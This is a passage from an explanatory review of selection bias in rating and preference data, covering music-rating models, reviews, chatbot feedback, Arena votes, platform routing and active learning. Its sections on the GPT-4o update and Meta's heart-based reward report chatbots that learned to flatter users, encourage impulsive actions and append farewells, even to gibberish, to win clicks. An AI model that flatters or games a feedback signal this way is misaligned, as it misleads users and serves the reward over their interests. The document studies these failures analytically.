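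The second part, which they call CPT-v, works like five biased coins, one for each star value. Once a listener has an opinion worth $v$ stars, coin $v$ decides whether the rating gets recorded, and it comes up heads with probability $\mu_v$. For a listener in group $k$, a recorded rating of $v$ stars contributes $\mu_v\beta_{vdk}$ to the likelihood. A missing rating contributes

$$\sum_{v=1}^{5}(1-\mu_v)\,\beta_{vdk},$$

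which is the sum over possible answers that MNAR data require. The fitting procedure guesses each listener's group and missing ratings from the current parameters, re-estimates the parameters from those guesses, and repeats until little changes.

To estimate the coins, the researchers set aside 400 listeners. Bayes' rule gives $\mu_v$ as the share of all listener–song pairs with a volunteered rating of $v$ stars, divided by the share of random ratings that have $v$ stars:

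| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rating is recorded | 0.014 | 0.011 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.225 |

A five-star opinion was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star opinion, which raises the average rating. Suppose 50% of listeners would give a song one star, 20% two, 15% three, 10% four and 5% five, for a mean of 2.0. Given how likely each opinion was to be recorded, only 3.1% of listeners would rate the song. Five-star ratings would make up 37% of the recorded ratings, and the recorded mean would be 3.4.

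The researchers fixed the coins at these values, trained the model on about 218,000 volunteered ratings and tested it on 50,000 random ones. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.7148 stars, compared with 1.2126 for the best mixture model that ignored selection. Adding groups to the second model improved its fit to the volunteered ratings but made its predictions for the random songs slightly worse.

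### Why the volunteered ratings were not enough

Most platforms don't have random ratings from 400 people, so the researchers also trained a model on volunteered ratings alone. It learned people's tastes together with the probability that they would volunteer a rating of each value. This model still beat the one that ignored selection, but it did much worse than the one with those probabilities fixed in advance. Its solution treated almost every missing rating as a two.

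In the worked example, 1.1% of all listeners volunteer a five-star rating for the song. It may be that 5% of listeners love it and 22.5% of those rate it, or that only 1.1% love it and all of them rate it. Both explanations fit the song's data equally well, because the data determine only the product of $\mu_v$ and the share of listeners with that opinion, not either factor on its own. The listeners who didn't rate the song could all have given it two stars, or all have given it five.

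Marlin and colleagues tried to prevent bad solutions by adding a prior, which acted like extra data. It pulled the model's estimates of how likely a rating of each star value was to be observed towards the values from the 400 listeners. They gave the prior a weight of between 200 and 100,000 observations for each star value. Even the largest weight was small compared with the training grid, which has 10 million cells (10,000 listeners by 1,000 songs), about 98% of them empty.

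Differences between songs can break the tie in principle. Let $\phi_{dv}$ be the share of all listeners who volunteer a $v$-star rating for song $d$. Dividing it by $\mu_v$ gives the share who hold that opinion, and those shares must add up to 1:

$$\sum_{v=1}^{5}\frac{\phi_{dv}}{\mu_v}=1.$$

Each song gives one such equation. In his doctoral thesis, Marlin proved that five songs with sufficiently different patterns of ratings determine all five coins. The proof assumes that the same coins apply to every song. If they don't, solving the equations can give "probabilities" above 1. When the songs' patterns are similar, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer.

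CPT-v assumes that the chance of someone rating an item depends only on the rating they would give it, which fails badly for films. In *Unsupervised Learning with Non-Ignorable Missing Data*, Marlin, Roweis and Zemel fitted CPT-v to EachMovie, a set of film ratings in which nearly everyone had rated a few blockbusters, and got an uninformative solution. Based on a similar failure with simulated data, they suggest that the blockbusters caused this. If people rate an item whatever they think of it, the model can fit those ratings only by raising the probability that ratings are reported. It must also fit the missing ratings, so it attributes them to a single star value and raises the probability of reporting each of the other four almost to 1.

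For the thesis, Marlin repeated the LaunchCast experiment with a more flexible model of taste. These are the average errors, converted to stars:

| How the model treats selection | Random songs | Chosen songs |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| Learns the coins from volunteered ratings | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Takes the coins from a random sample | 0.71 | 1.25 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two columns. A team that tested on held-out volunteered ratings, as is usual, would have kept the model that did worst on songs in general. Marlin and colleagues describe the extreme case, a site where only five-star ratings appear. A model trained there predicts five stars for everything and scores perfectly on held-out data, even if people would give one star to every item they haven't rated.

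### What the listener chose and what the station played

The coins are easy to misread as a measure of people's willingness to speak up. A rating enters the database only if the station plays the song and the listener then decides to rate it, so each coin is a product:

$$\mu_v=P(\text{heard}\mid v)\times P(\text{rated}\mid\text{heard},v).$$

The questionnaire asked only about the second factor. In it, 94% of respondents said they very often rate songs they love, and 78% said the same of songs they hate. If those percentages roughly match the rating probabilities, the second factor is about 1.2 times as large for loved songs, and the other factor must be about 13 times as large to give the overall ratio of 16. This split is crude because "very often" isn't a probability, but it suggests that most of the skew towards five stars came from what listeners heard. That is plausible for a station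 that people had been training to play songs they like.

When a recommender alone determines which items people rate, a model like CPT-v learns the recommender's selection rule, as Marlin and colleagues warned before the LaunchCast study.

Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, took a step towards separating the two. Their Logit-vd model gives every song its own exposure term $b_d$ alongside a term $a_v$ for the star value:

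$$P(\text{recorded}\mid v,d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a_v+b_d)}}.$$

A heavily promoted song then gets a high $b_d$, so the model can account for the song's many ratings without changing the coins. The model predicted random songs slightly better than CPT-v. But $b_d$ is the same for all listeners, while LaunchCast chose songs to suit each listener's tastes, so $a_v$ still reflects some of the station's selection.

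### Voluntary reviews

Research on reviews has mostly lacked a benchmark like LaunchCast's random sample, because businesses such as hotels don't assign guests to randomly chosen stays. Still, the ratings people choose to give clearly skew positive. When Marlin and colleagues wrote about YouTube's ratings, about 90% of them were the maximum. Lyu and colleagues invited people to rate 50 popular films online and in two months received 707 ratings from 552 people, mostly for films they liked.

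Guo, Kong and Liu (2025) describe the pattern for hotels in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*. Guests who had a terrible night write reviews, while those whose stay was just okay don't bother. Two hotels can then have the same average rating even if one mildly pleased nearly everyone and the other had many indifferent guests who didn't leave reviews.

Their model covers a single item and, as in CPT-v, gives each rating value its own probability of being reported. In their simplest example, half the raters would give one star and half would give two. The one-star raters always report their rating, and the two-star raters report theirs with probability $q$. As ratings accumulate, the recorded average tends to $(1+2q)/(1+q)$. If $q=0.1$, that is about 1.09, although the true average is 1.5.

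Guo and colleagues study a single item, so they can't use differences between items to learn how likely people are to report their ratings. They assume instead that everyone's reporting probability is at least some known $q$, and look for an estimate whose worst-case error is small. Their method depends on whether the number of people who didn't give a rating is known. A lecturer knows how many students skipped the course evaluation, and can fill in each missing rating with a weighted average of the lowest and highest scores, giving more weight to whichever is more common among the ratings received. A film site doesn't know how many people saw a film, so it would compute one average after scaling down the counts of high ratings and another after scaling down the counts of low ones, then take the midpoint.

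*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) proposes using AI-generated measurements to make up for the same lack of information in voluntary satisfaction scores and customer reviews.

### Newer rating models

Most later work still models the ratings and their absence together, with richer versions of both parts. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization with Non-random Missing Data* (2014) replaces the hidden groups in Marlin and Zemel's mixture model with matrix factorization, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. The new model predicted better than the mixture model and better than the same factorization without a missingness part. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) keeps a common function relating a rating's value to its chance of being observed, but adds a separate parameter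 for each user–item pair.

*Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness* (2026) fits two linked models, one to the ratings and one to the pattern of which ratings exist, so that what people chose to rate helps to predict how they rated it. This improved predictions on MovieLens 100K, a standard set of film ratings, which shows that people's choices carry information about their tastes. But users had also chosen which films to rate in the test data, so the experiment can't show that the predictions are right for films they left unrated. That matters because in the LaunchCast data, the model that looked best on songs people had chosen to rate was the worst on randomly selected songs.

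*Synthetic Nearest Neighbors* (2026) instead looks for a part of the ratings grid that is mostly filled in. Its simulated users tend to rate films they strongly like or dislike and skip the rest. Some enthusiasts rate many films, though, and some famous films have many ratings, which gives the method a dense block of ratings to work from.

Researchers still test corrections on the LaunchCast ratings, but recent gains are smaller than the early ones. In *PUID*, Li (2026) uses the random ratings to measure how often a model ranks a song the listener liked above one the listener disliked. Guessing scores 0.5. Matrix factorization scored 0.587 with no correction and 0.593 when ratings were weighted by their propensities. Li's best method, which also allows for unrecorded causes of selection, scored 0.618. On a data set of coats, the best correction raised the score from 0.661 to 0.684. The gain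 was much larger for short videos, from 0.678 to 0.772, but Li had created the biased training data for that test by deleting ratings according to estimated propensities. Corrections tend to look good when the selection follows the kind of rule they were built for.

### From stars to comparisons

Li's score deserves more weight here than the 41% drop in error that Marlin and colleagues reported, because the score depends only on order. People give most random songs low ratings, so a model can cut its error a great deal by lowering all its predictions by the same amount. That wouldn't help a reward model, which learns only differences. Lower predictions can't fully explain the LaunchCast results, though, because Marlin and Zemel found that modelling selection also improved the ranking of random songs.

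A comparison records which response is better, but not whether either is good. If annotators share the same tastes, skipping pairs in which both responses are poor is selection on the text, which doesn't change the split of verdicts. Annotators might instead be more likely to answer when the winner is better, with probability proportional to $e^{k\,r(\text{winner})}$. This is the earlier bonus $kf$ with the reward itself as the feature, so the learned reward is $(1+k)r$. Every gap in reward grows by the same factor, and the ranking stays correct.

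When users' tastes differ, the level of their ratings matters again because it affects who answers. Suppose a developer builds comparisons by pairing star ratings from the same user. Half the users would give song A five stars and song B four, and the other half would give A one star and B two, so users are evenly split on which song is better. If users submit each rating independently with the LaunchCast probabilities, 1.4% of the first half and 0.015% of the second submit both ratings. About 99% of the resulting comparisons then favour A. Every user reports their tastes accurately, but nearly all the comparisons come from people who love both songs.

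A direct comparison should be much less vulnerable to this bias, because the annotator sees both responses together and one answer covers both. It is also easier to tell what annotators saw but didn't rate. LaunchCast's database couldn't distinguish a song that a listener ignored from one the station never played, whereas a chat platform can log every pair it displays. The sixteenfold ratio between five-star and one-star opinions probably owes more to which songs the station played than to which ones listeners chose to rate, so it is a poor guess for comparisons. A thumbs-up on a single response is closer to a song rating, since it judges one item on its own and the user gives it unprompted.

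In other ways, comparisons are harder to handle. Every song in the LaunchCast pool had at least 500 ratings, and every listener in the training data had at least ten. These repeated ratings made it possible to sort listeners into groups and give each song its own exposure term. Chatbot users mostly write new prompts and receive new responses, so a comparison may get only one judgment. A selection model for comparisons therefore has to use text features that recur across prompts, such as length or flattery.

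The equation that determines the coins does have a version for two outcomes. Marlin adapted his proof from earlier work by Glonek on yes-or-no data, and only two unknown probabilities are involved. As a worked example, take comparisons between a flattering response and a plain one. As before, people answer 16.5% of the time when they prefer the flattering response and 10% of the time when they prefer the plain one. Half of them prefer flattery on coding prompts and 20% on travel prompts. Of all the coding comparisons displayed, 8.25% come back with a verdict for flattery and 5% with a verdict against it. For travel the figures are 3.3% and 8%. Writing $\mu_F$ and $\mu_P$ for the two answering probabilities,

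$$\frac{0.0825}{\mu_F}+\frac{0.05}{\mu_P}=1,\qquad \frac{0.033}{\mu_F}+\frac{0.08}{\mu_P}=1.$$

The only solution is $\mu_F=0.165$ and $\mu_P=0.10$, and dividing by these recovers the true splits. The log of skipped comparisons was enough to do this without a random sample, assuming that people's readiness to answer depends on the verdict and not on the topic.

If people answer travel comparisons a fifth less often, whichever response they prefer, the split of the recorded travel verdicts stays the same, and so does everything about coding. But the equations now give $\mu_F=0.283$ and $\mu_P=0.071$, and the estimated share preferring flattery on coding prompts falls to 29%. The true share is 50% and the uncorrected estimate is 62%, so the correction has made the error larger. Two real topics could easily differ by more than a fifth in how often people answer.

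## Self-selection in preference data for language models

LaunchCast's listeners chose which songs to rate but didn't write them. Chatbot users usually write the prompt and judge the responses, so what they care about shapes a comparison before they decide whether to state a preference.

### When the author of the prompt is also the judge

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar draw the problem as a causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. The prompt affects the responses, and the prompt and responses together determine the reward a person feels. If a platform hands out prompts at random, what a person values affects only that reward. If people write their own prompts, it affects the prompt too:

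$$\text{prompt}\;\longleftarrow\;\text{what the user values}\;\longrightarrow\;\text{reward}.$$

A user's values are then a confounder, because they influence both which texts the user judges and what verdicts the user gives. A reward model trained on such data can't easily distinguish prompts that call for a certain kind of response from prompts that just attract people who like that kind of response.

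Recording what each user values solves the problem only if users with different values judge similar texts, a condition that statisticians call overlap. If the people who care most about safety write only dangerous prompts, their judgments can't show how they would choose between two recipes. The model has to extrapolate from features that dangerous prompts and recipes share.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well models guess, using HH-RLHF, the public data set from the Anthropic project that Bai and colleagues described. One part contains ordinary requests, with judgments of which response is more helpful. The other contains attempts to provoke harmful responses, with judgments of which response is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already filled in the missing judgments with synthetic labels, so every comparison had labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

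With both verdicts available, the researchers could vary how often an annotator's objective matched the type of prompt. At a match rate of 0.5, objective and prompt type are unrelated. At 1.0, the helpfulness judgments cover only ordinary requests and the harmlessness judgments cover only provocations, as in the original data. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with match rates from 0.5 to 1.0, and trained three kinds of reward model on them. All three used the same fixed numerical summary of the text, produced by the language model Llama-3-8B.

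The simple model fed the summary and the annotator's objective into one small neural network. The two-headed model first built a representation from the text alone, then passed it to one of two output networks, one for each objective. The adversarial model added another network that predicted the objective from the representation, and training adjusted the representation to make those predictions fail. This was meant to remove traces of the prompt type while keeping the features that matter for the reward.

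These are the accuracies, in percent, on comparisons the models had not seen:

| Match rate in training | Mismatched cases: simple | Two-headed | Adversarial | Matched cases: simple | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

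At full confounding, all three models score below 55% on mismatched cases, where guessing would score 50%. The adversarial model does worst, although it is the best at every lower match rate. A better architecture can make better use of the overlap in the data, but it can't make up for missing overlap.

Even a small share of mismatched training comparisons can greatly improve scores on mismatched cases, depending on the model. When a tenth of the comparisons are mismatched (a match rate of 0.9), the adversarial model regains 5.4 of the 10.2 points between its worst and best scores on these cases, while the simple model regains only 1.0 of 5.1.

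Accuracy on matched cases rose as the confounding got worse. If a team's test data matched objectives to prompts in the same way as its training data, the team would see its scores improve while the model got worse on everything else. The LaunchCast researchers had the same problem when they tested on songs that listeners had chosen to rate.

However, the annotators in this experiment did not self-select. The researchers simulated the annotators' objectives and told the models what they were, whereas a chat platform rarely knows what a user values. Helpfulness and harmlessness also probably conflict more sharply than the tastes of two ordinary users. The fall from 63.7% to 53.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the damage in real chat logs, which could be smaller because the conflict is milder, or larger because the objectives are hidden.

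In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied features that tend to occur together. They took responses with scores for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the first score plus three quarters of the second. They trained the models only on the texts and the resulting preferences, then tested them on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two features were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6, and 57.8% when it was 0.9. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63. People who write their own prompts could strengthen such correlations, for example if experts ask most of the questions that get accurate answers full of jargon.

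### How often people answer

In ordinary products, people rarely click a rating button. Nam and colleagues followed 372 users of Google's coding assistant for nine weeks and found thumbs ratings in only 2% of conversations. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng et al., 2026) looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Users typed a complaint 199 times but clicked "dislike" only 65 times. The researchers also flagged about 15,000 cases in which users repeated or rephrased a request, though some of those users may only have wanted another version. All of these users had opted in to sharing their logs, so the sample was self-selected even before anyone gave feedback.

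People who visit a site to compare models answer far more often. *Search Arena* (2025) is a version of Chatbot Arena for models that can search the web, and about half of the roughly 24,000 conversations in its dataset include a vote. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out that Arena gives people an incentive to vote by revealing the models' names only to those who do. They also note that the data reflect both the decision to use Arena and the decision to vote.

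Arena lets undecided visitors vote for a tie or reject both responses, which should reduce selection on strength of feeling. In the votes that Fradkin and colleagues studied, 17% were ties and 15% rejected both responses. Researchers often lose this advantage by discarding ties. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French government's arena Compar:IA, excludes ties and turns on which nobody voted. In 19% of the remaining votes, users had chosen the two models as well as the prompt.

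### Who answers, and when

The size of the bias depends on who gives feedback and when, not only on the response rate. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 84% had given feedback through the interface, but this isn't a response rate because the researchers had deliberately sought people who had. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written comments. Both associations were weak. More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35. Among those who had never given feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could, so some silence had nothing to do with users' opinions.

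Much of the feedback that people type into chats comes from long conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched a large public collection of chats for remarks such as corrections and thanks. Conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole collection. Part of this gap exists because users can't comment on a response before the second turn, which also means that someone who leaves after one bad answer contributes no feedback. Typed feedback is still much more common than feedback given by clicking. It appeared in 454 of the first 1,000 conversations with more than one turn.

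Volunteer projects reach many more people than paid ones. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the Anthropic data set had 143 annotators for about 339,000 conversations, or about 2,400 each. OpenAssistant, which recruited volunteers, had 13,500 people for about 66,000 conversations, or about five each, and Arena had about 90,000 people for 243,000 conversations, or fewer than three each. Having many annotators limits the effect of a few prolific workers' quirks, but it does not correct a skew that most of the annotators share. The Arena team, for example, expected its visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

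Reddit voters are another kind of volunteer. The Stanford Human Preferences data set pairs comments on the same post and treats the newer one as preferred if it has the higher score. This rule keeps older comments from winning just because they had longer to collect votes. It can't correct for who opened the thread, or for readers who vote on the first comments they see and never reach the rest. Readers also vote on one comment at a time, so these comparisons share the weakness of pairs built from separate star ratings.

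There is good evidence that people's tastes differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimated individual Arena users' preferences and then simulated choosing among ten models' responses. In the simulation, the response chosen using the prompt alone beat the best single model's response 54% of the time, and also using the user's tastes raised this to 65%.

Age accounts for some of the variation. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, recruiting set numbers from 22 demographic groups. A model's rank differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political affiliations and 1.3 between ethnic groups. In the UK, one Mistral model ranked second among people aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those 55 and over. A site with mostly young visitors could therefore produce a ranking that doesn't suit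 older people.

However, participants chose their own topics, and topics vary with age, as they did in PRISM, so some of the age gap may come from what people asked. In the earlier formula, this kind of bias depends on the covariance between people's preferences and their propensity to answer. Petrova and colleagues showed that preferences vary, and Cooper and Zafiroglu found hints that propensities do too, but neither study measured whether the two are correlated.

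Chen and colleagues offer some reassurance that comparisons can remain stable as voters and their standards change. They followed votes on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of votes that rejected both responses rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

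That result covers only people who vote, so it would not reveal a bias shared by every wave of visitors. It also doesn't apply to thumbs ratings, which measure an answer against the user's own standard, as a vote against both responses does. If users of ordinary products became pickier in the same way, a thumbs-down from 2024 would mean something different from one from 2023.

Users who do answer may also click carelessly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, studied the side-by-side choices that ChatGPT sometimes offers. They propose showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a careful user prefers the stronger model's response, and let $\eta_j$, between 0 and 1, be how attentive user $j$ is. That user picks the stronger model's response with probability

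$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

The judgments alone aren't enough to estimate both $\mu$ and a user's attentiveness. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu=0.6$, or only 20% attentive with $\mu=1$. In their main analysis, Cai and Li therefore assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and they keep only the judgments of users who seem attentive. When tastes differ, this assumption can make the filter select users by taste as well as attentiveness. For example, if $\mu=0.7$ and a careful user likes the two models equally, the estimate of that user's attentiveness tends to zero and the filter discards their judgments. The method also doesn't model people who see the two responses and choose neither.

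### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that added thumbs ratings as a reward signal. The update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the problem. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

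Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model.

An A/B test randomly assigns people to the old or the new model, but it doesn't ensure that the people who respond are a random sample. Two of the measures OpenAI uses in such tests, thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, come only from users who choose to answer. A third, patterns of use, covers everyone in the test. If people had used the flattering model more, that would suggest they really liked it, at least for a while. If only the thumbs ratings had improved, selection would be a more plausible explanation. OpenAI did not publish separate results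 for these measures or explain how training treated unrated responses.

### Training on hearts

Meta published far more detail about a similar experiment. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million responses to predict whether a response would get a heart. They oversampled responses with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. Oversampling is harmless on its own because it shifts only the intercept, as in a case-control study.

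Their treatment of silence matters more. They labelled every response without a heart as 0, so a user who loved a response and didn't click counts the same as one who hated it. If people give hearts only to responses they like, the model learns a product:

$$P(\text{heart})=P(\text{liked})\times P(\text{heart}\mid\text{liked}).$$

The second factor varied greatly with the situation. Hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Suppose users like half of all messages and give a heart to 0.2% of the ones they like, which yields the overall rate of 0.1%. The 0.2% rate for messages with "bye" could equally mean that users like all of them, or that users like half of them, as usual, but are twice as likely to give a heart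 to a message they like because the conversation is over.

Han and colleagues then trained chat models on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. They compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the version with none. Its tone became more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. The version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

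In the most heavily trained version, the share of responses containing "bye" also rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Users who type gibberish have presumably not asked to end the conversation, so the model had learned when people click as well as what they like.

Goodbyes explain little of the overall gain, though. If a message with "bye" still attracts twice the usual number of hearts, the extra goodbyes would raise the total by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone. People may have liked the warmer responses more, or the warmth may have made already satisfied users more likely to click. The size of the gain doesn't settle which, because a 28% rise means 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, and the test can't show what users who left no heart thought.

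Meta's retention data offer some evidence of a real preference. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The analysis adjusted for how much they used the chatbot that day. But it compared different people, and enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and come back more often, so it doesn't establish that making the chatbot warmer brings users back.

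Selection clearly affected the reward at Meta, since the goodbyes are hard to explain otherwise. Neither company compared its volunteers with a random sample of users, so a real taste for flattery and selective clicking both remain plausible explanations for the flattery, and they call for different remedies. If flattery appeals only to the people who click, judgments from a random sample would correct the reward. If most users like it in the moment, the random sample would like it too, and the developer would have to decide whether momentary liking is the right target.

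### The same comparisons, judged by other people

The most direct test would be to give the same comparisons to people who chose to judge them and to randomly assigned annotators. No such study of language-model responses seems to exist, so nobody knows how large the bias from self-selection is. Researchers have instead asked experts to rejudge comparisons that volunteers had already voted on.

For *Chatbot Arena*, graduate students at Berkeley did this for 160 randomly chosen battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced one of two weaker models. They didn't know which model had written which response, and they had instructions to check facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the visitors had:

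| Opponent | Visitors | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

In log-odds, the visitors' figures are between 0.38 and 0.96 lower than the experts'. For selection alone to explain these gaps, visitors who preferred the weaker model would have to have been about 1.5 to 2.6 times as likely to vote as those who preferred GPT-4-Turbo. *Chatbot Arena* gives a simpler explanation, that visitors made mistakes or missed factual errors. Carelessness pulls results towards 50–50, and the experts had been told to be careful, so most of the gap probably isn't due to selection.

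*VisionArena* (2024), which covers questions about images, found closer agreement between volunteers and experts. Four PhD students served as the experts and judged 516 battles. Model scores based on their judgments correlated at 0.88 with scores based on public votes. On a subset of 100 battles, excluding ties, the volunteers agreed with the experts about which model was better 72% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (77%).

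In both studies, the visitors and experts differed in other ways besides whether they had volunteered. The visitors had written the prompts and knew what they wanted, while the experts had more time or training. The samples also included only battles with a vote, so they excluded visitors who read two responses and left without voting.

Agreement rates would be a weak test even with better samples. Suppose experts are evenly split between a flattering response and a plain one. A volunteer then agrees with a randomly chosen expert half the time, whether volunteers choose the flattering response 50% or 62% of the time. To detect volunteers' extra preference for flattery, a study would have to compare how often each group chooses the flattering response.

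## Routing and filtering by the platform

Annotators decide whether to answer, but the platform decides what they see and which of their answers to keep. A judgment enters the training data only if it gets through all three steps, so its propensity is a product:

$$P(S=1)=P(\text{shown})\times P(\text{answered}\mid\text{shown})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{answered}).$$

The platform sets the first and last factors, and in principle it knows them exactly. The two carry different risks because the platform chooses what to show before anyone has judged it, while filtering happens afterwards and can depend on the content of the judgments.

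### Who gets which comparison

If a platform routes comparisons using only recorded information, such as the topic, the annotator's profile or earlier judgments, the judgments it leaves out are missing at random (MAR). The platform can also save the probability of each assignment, which nobody can do for a user's decision to click.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the preference data sets available to outside researchers don't reliably identify annotators and often lack detailed routing logs. Data that are missing at random (MAR) given the platform's routing records can therefore be missing not at random (MNAR) for researchers who don't have those records.

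Active learning sends annotators the comparisons expected to improve the model most, often those whose outcome the current model predicts with the least confidence. The choice depends on the text and the judgments collected so far, both of which the platform has on record. But the model changes after every round, so the selection probabilities are hard to reconstruct unless the platform saves them each round.

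Platforms that match by expertise assign prompts based on the topic and the annotator's credentials or track record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform sends every medical prompt to doctors and every recipe prompt to other people, and that 80% of doctors and 30% of other people prefer a technical answer to a plain one, whatever the topic. The reward model takes only text as input, so it learns to score technical answers 1.39 higher than plain ones on medical prompts and 0.85 lower on recipe prompts, although the topic doesn't affect anyone's preference. If doctors are 5% of the target population, 32.5% of that population prefers the technical answer, so the true reward gap is $-0.73$ on both topics.

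Doctors may well be the right judges of whether a medical answer is correct, but they are a poor guide to how much jargon patients want, and a single verdict mixes the two questions. The same confounding arises when users write their own prompts, but here the platform causes it by sending medical prompts only to doctors, and could stop doing so. Recording who judged each comparison would not separate the doctors' preferences from the effect of the topic, because only doctors judged the medical prompts.

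A platform can also choose the annotator and the comparison together, for instance by scoring every possible pairing and taking the best. It then needs to log a probability for each pairing, because separate totals for annotators and comparisons can look balanced even when the pairings are not. Suppose the platform sends all 500 comparisons about coding to one annotator and all 500 about poetry to another. Both annotators do the same amount of work and every comparison gets one judgment, but half of the 2,000 possible judgments had a probability of zero.

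A platform may send some comparisons to an AI judge, a language model that picks the better response. A natural rule is to accept the AI's choice when its confidence exceeds a threshold and to ask a person otherwise. The confidence is easy to log, but people then never label the comparisons on which the AI is confident, including those it gets wrong.

AI judges also have biases. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of Arena votes, notes that they favour particular answer positions and lengths. The *Chatbot Arena* researchers had both experts and GPT-4 rejudge the same set of visitors' battles. GPT-4 preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 78.8% of the time, 8 to 11 percentage points less often than the experts did.

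### Assignments that never happen

Weighting cannot correct for pairings that have zero probability of being judged. It lets collected judgments stand in for similar missing ones, and for these pairings there are none to use. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that when a selection rule ignores some items completely, the estimated average loss falls short, on average, by exactly what those items would have contributed, however carefully the rest are weighted.

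The remedy has to be in place before data collection starts. Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting at random with some small probability and otherwise following the usual selection rule. In the medical example, a platform could send 5% of comparisons to a randomly drawn annotator. If few of its annotators are doctors, nearly one medical prompt in twenty would reach someone who isn't. Even that little overlap can help a lot, as it did in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment.

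### When to correct active learning

If every comparison has some chance of being selected, an analyst can weight the training loss to undo the effect of active learning. Farquhar and colleagues found that this weighting sometimes makes the trained model worse.

They start from a pool of $N$ unlabelled items, from which a rule picks $M$ for labelling, one at a time. If $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked the $m$-th item from those still in the pool, that item's weight is

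$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right).$$

Picking uniformly at random gives every item a weight of 1. With a pool of 1,000 items and a budget of 100 labels, the first item picked gets a weight of 0.28 if the rule was five times as likely to pick it as a random draw, and 1.90 if the rule was half as likely.

These weights make the estimated loss of a fixed model unbiased. In a linear regression, training with them gave a nearly ideal fit from few labels. The researchers then trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to classify handwritten digits. The weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss, but networks trained with them were slightly less accurate than those trained without them. In variations on the experiment, the weights either reduced accuracy by a similarly small amount or made no difference.

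Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training data too closely, which makes its training loss look too low. Active learning picks unusually hard items, which makes the loss look too high. Removing the second error leaves nothing to offset the first. Linear regression hardly overfits, so only the second error mattered there.

They recommend weighting when little overfitting is likely, and usually when evaluating a finished model, because overfitting is no longer a concern. Of 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

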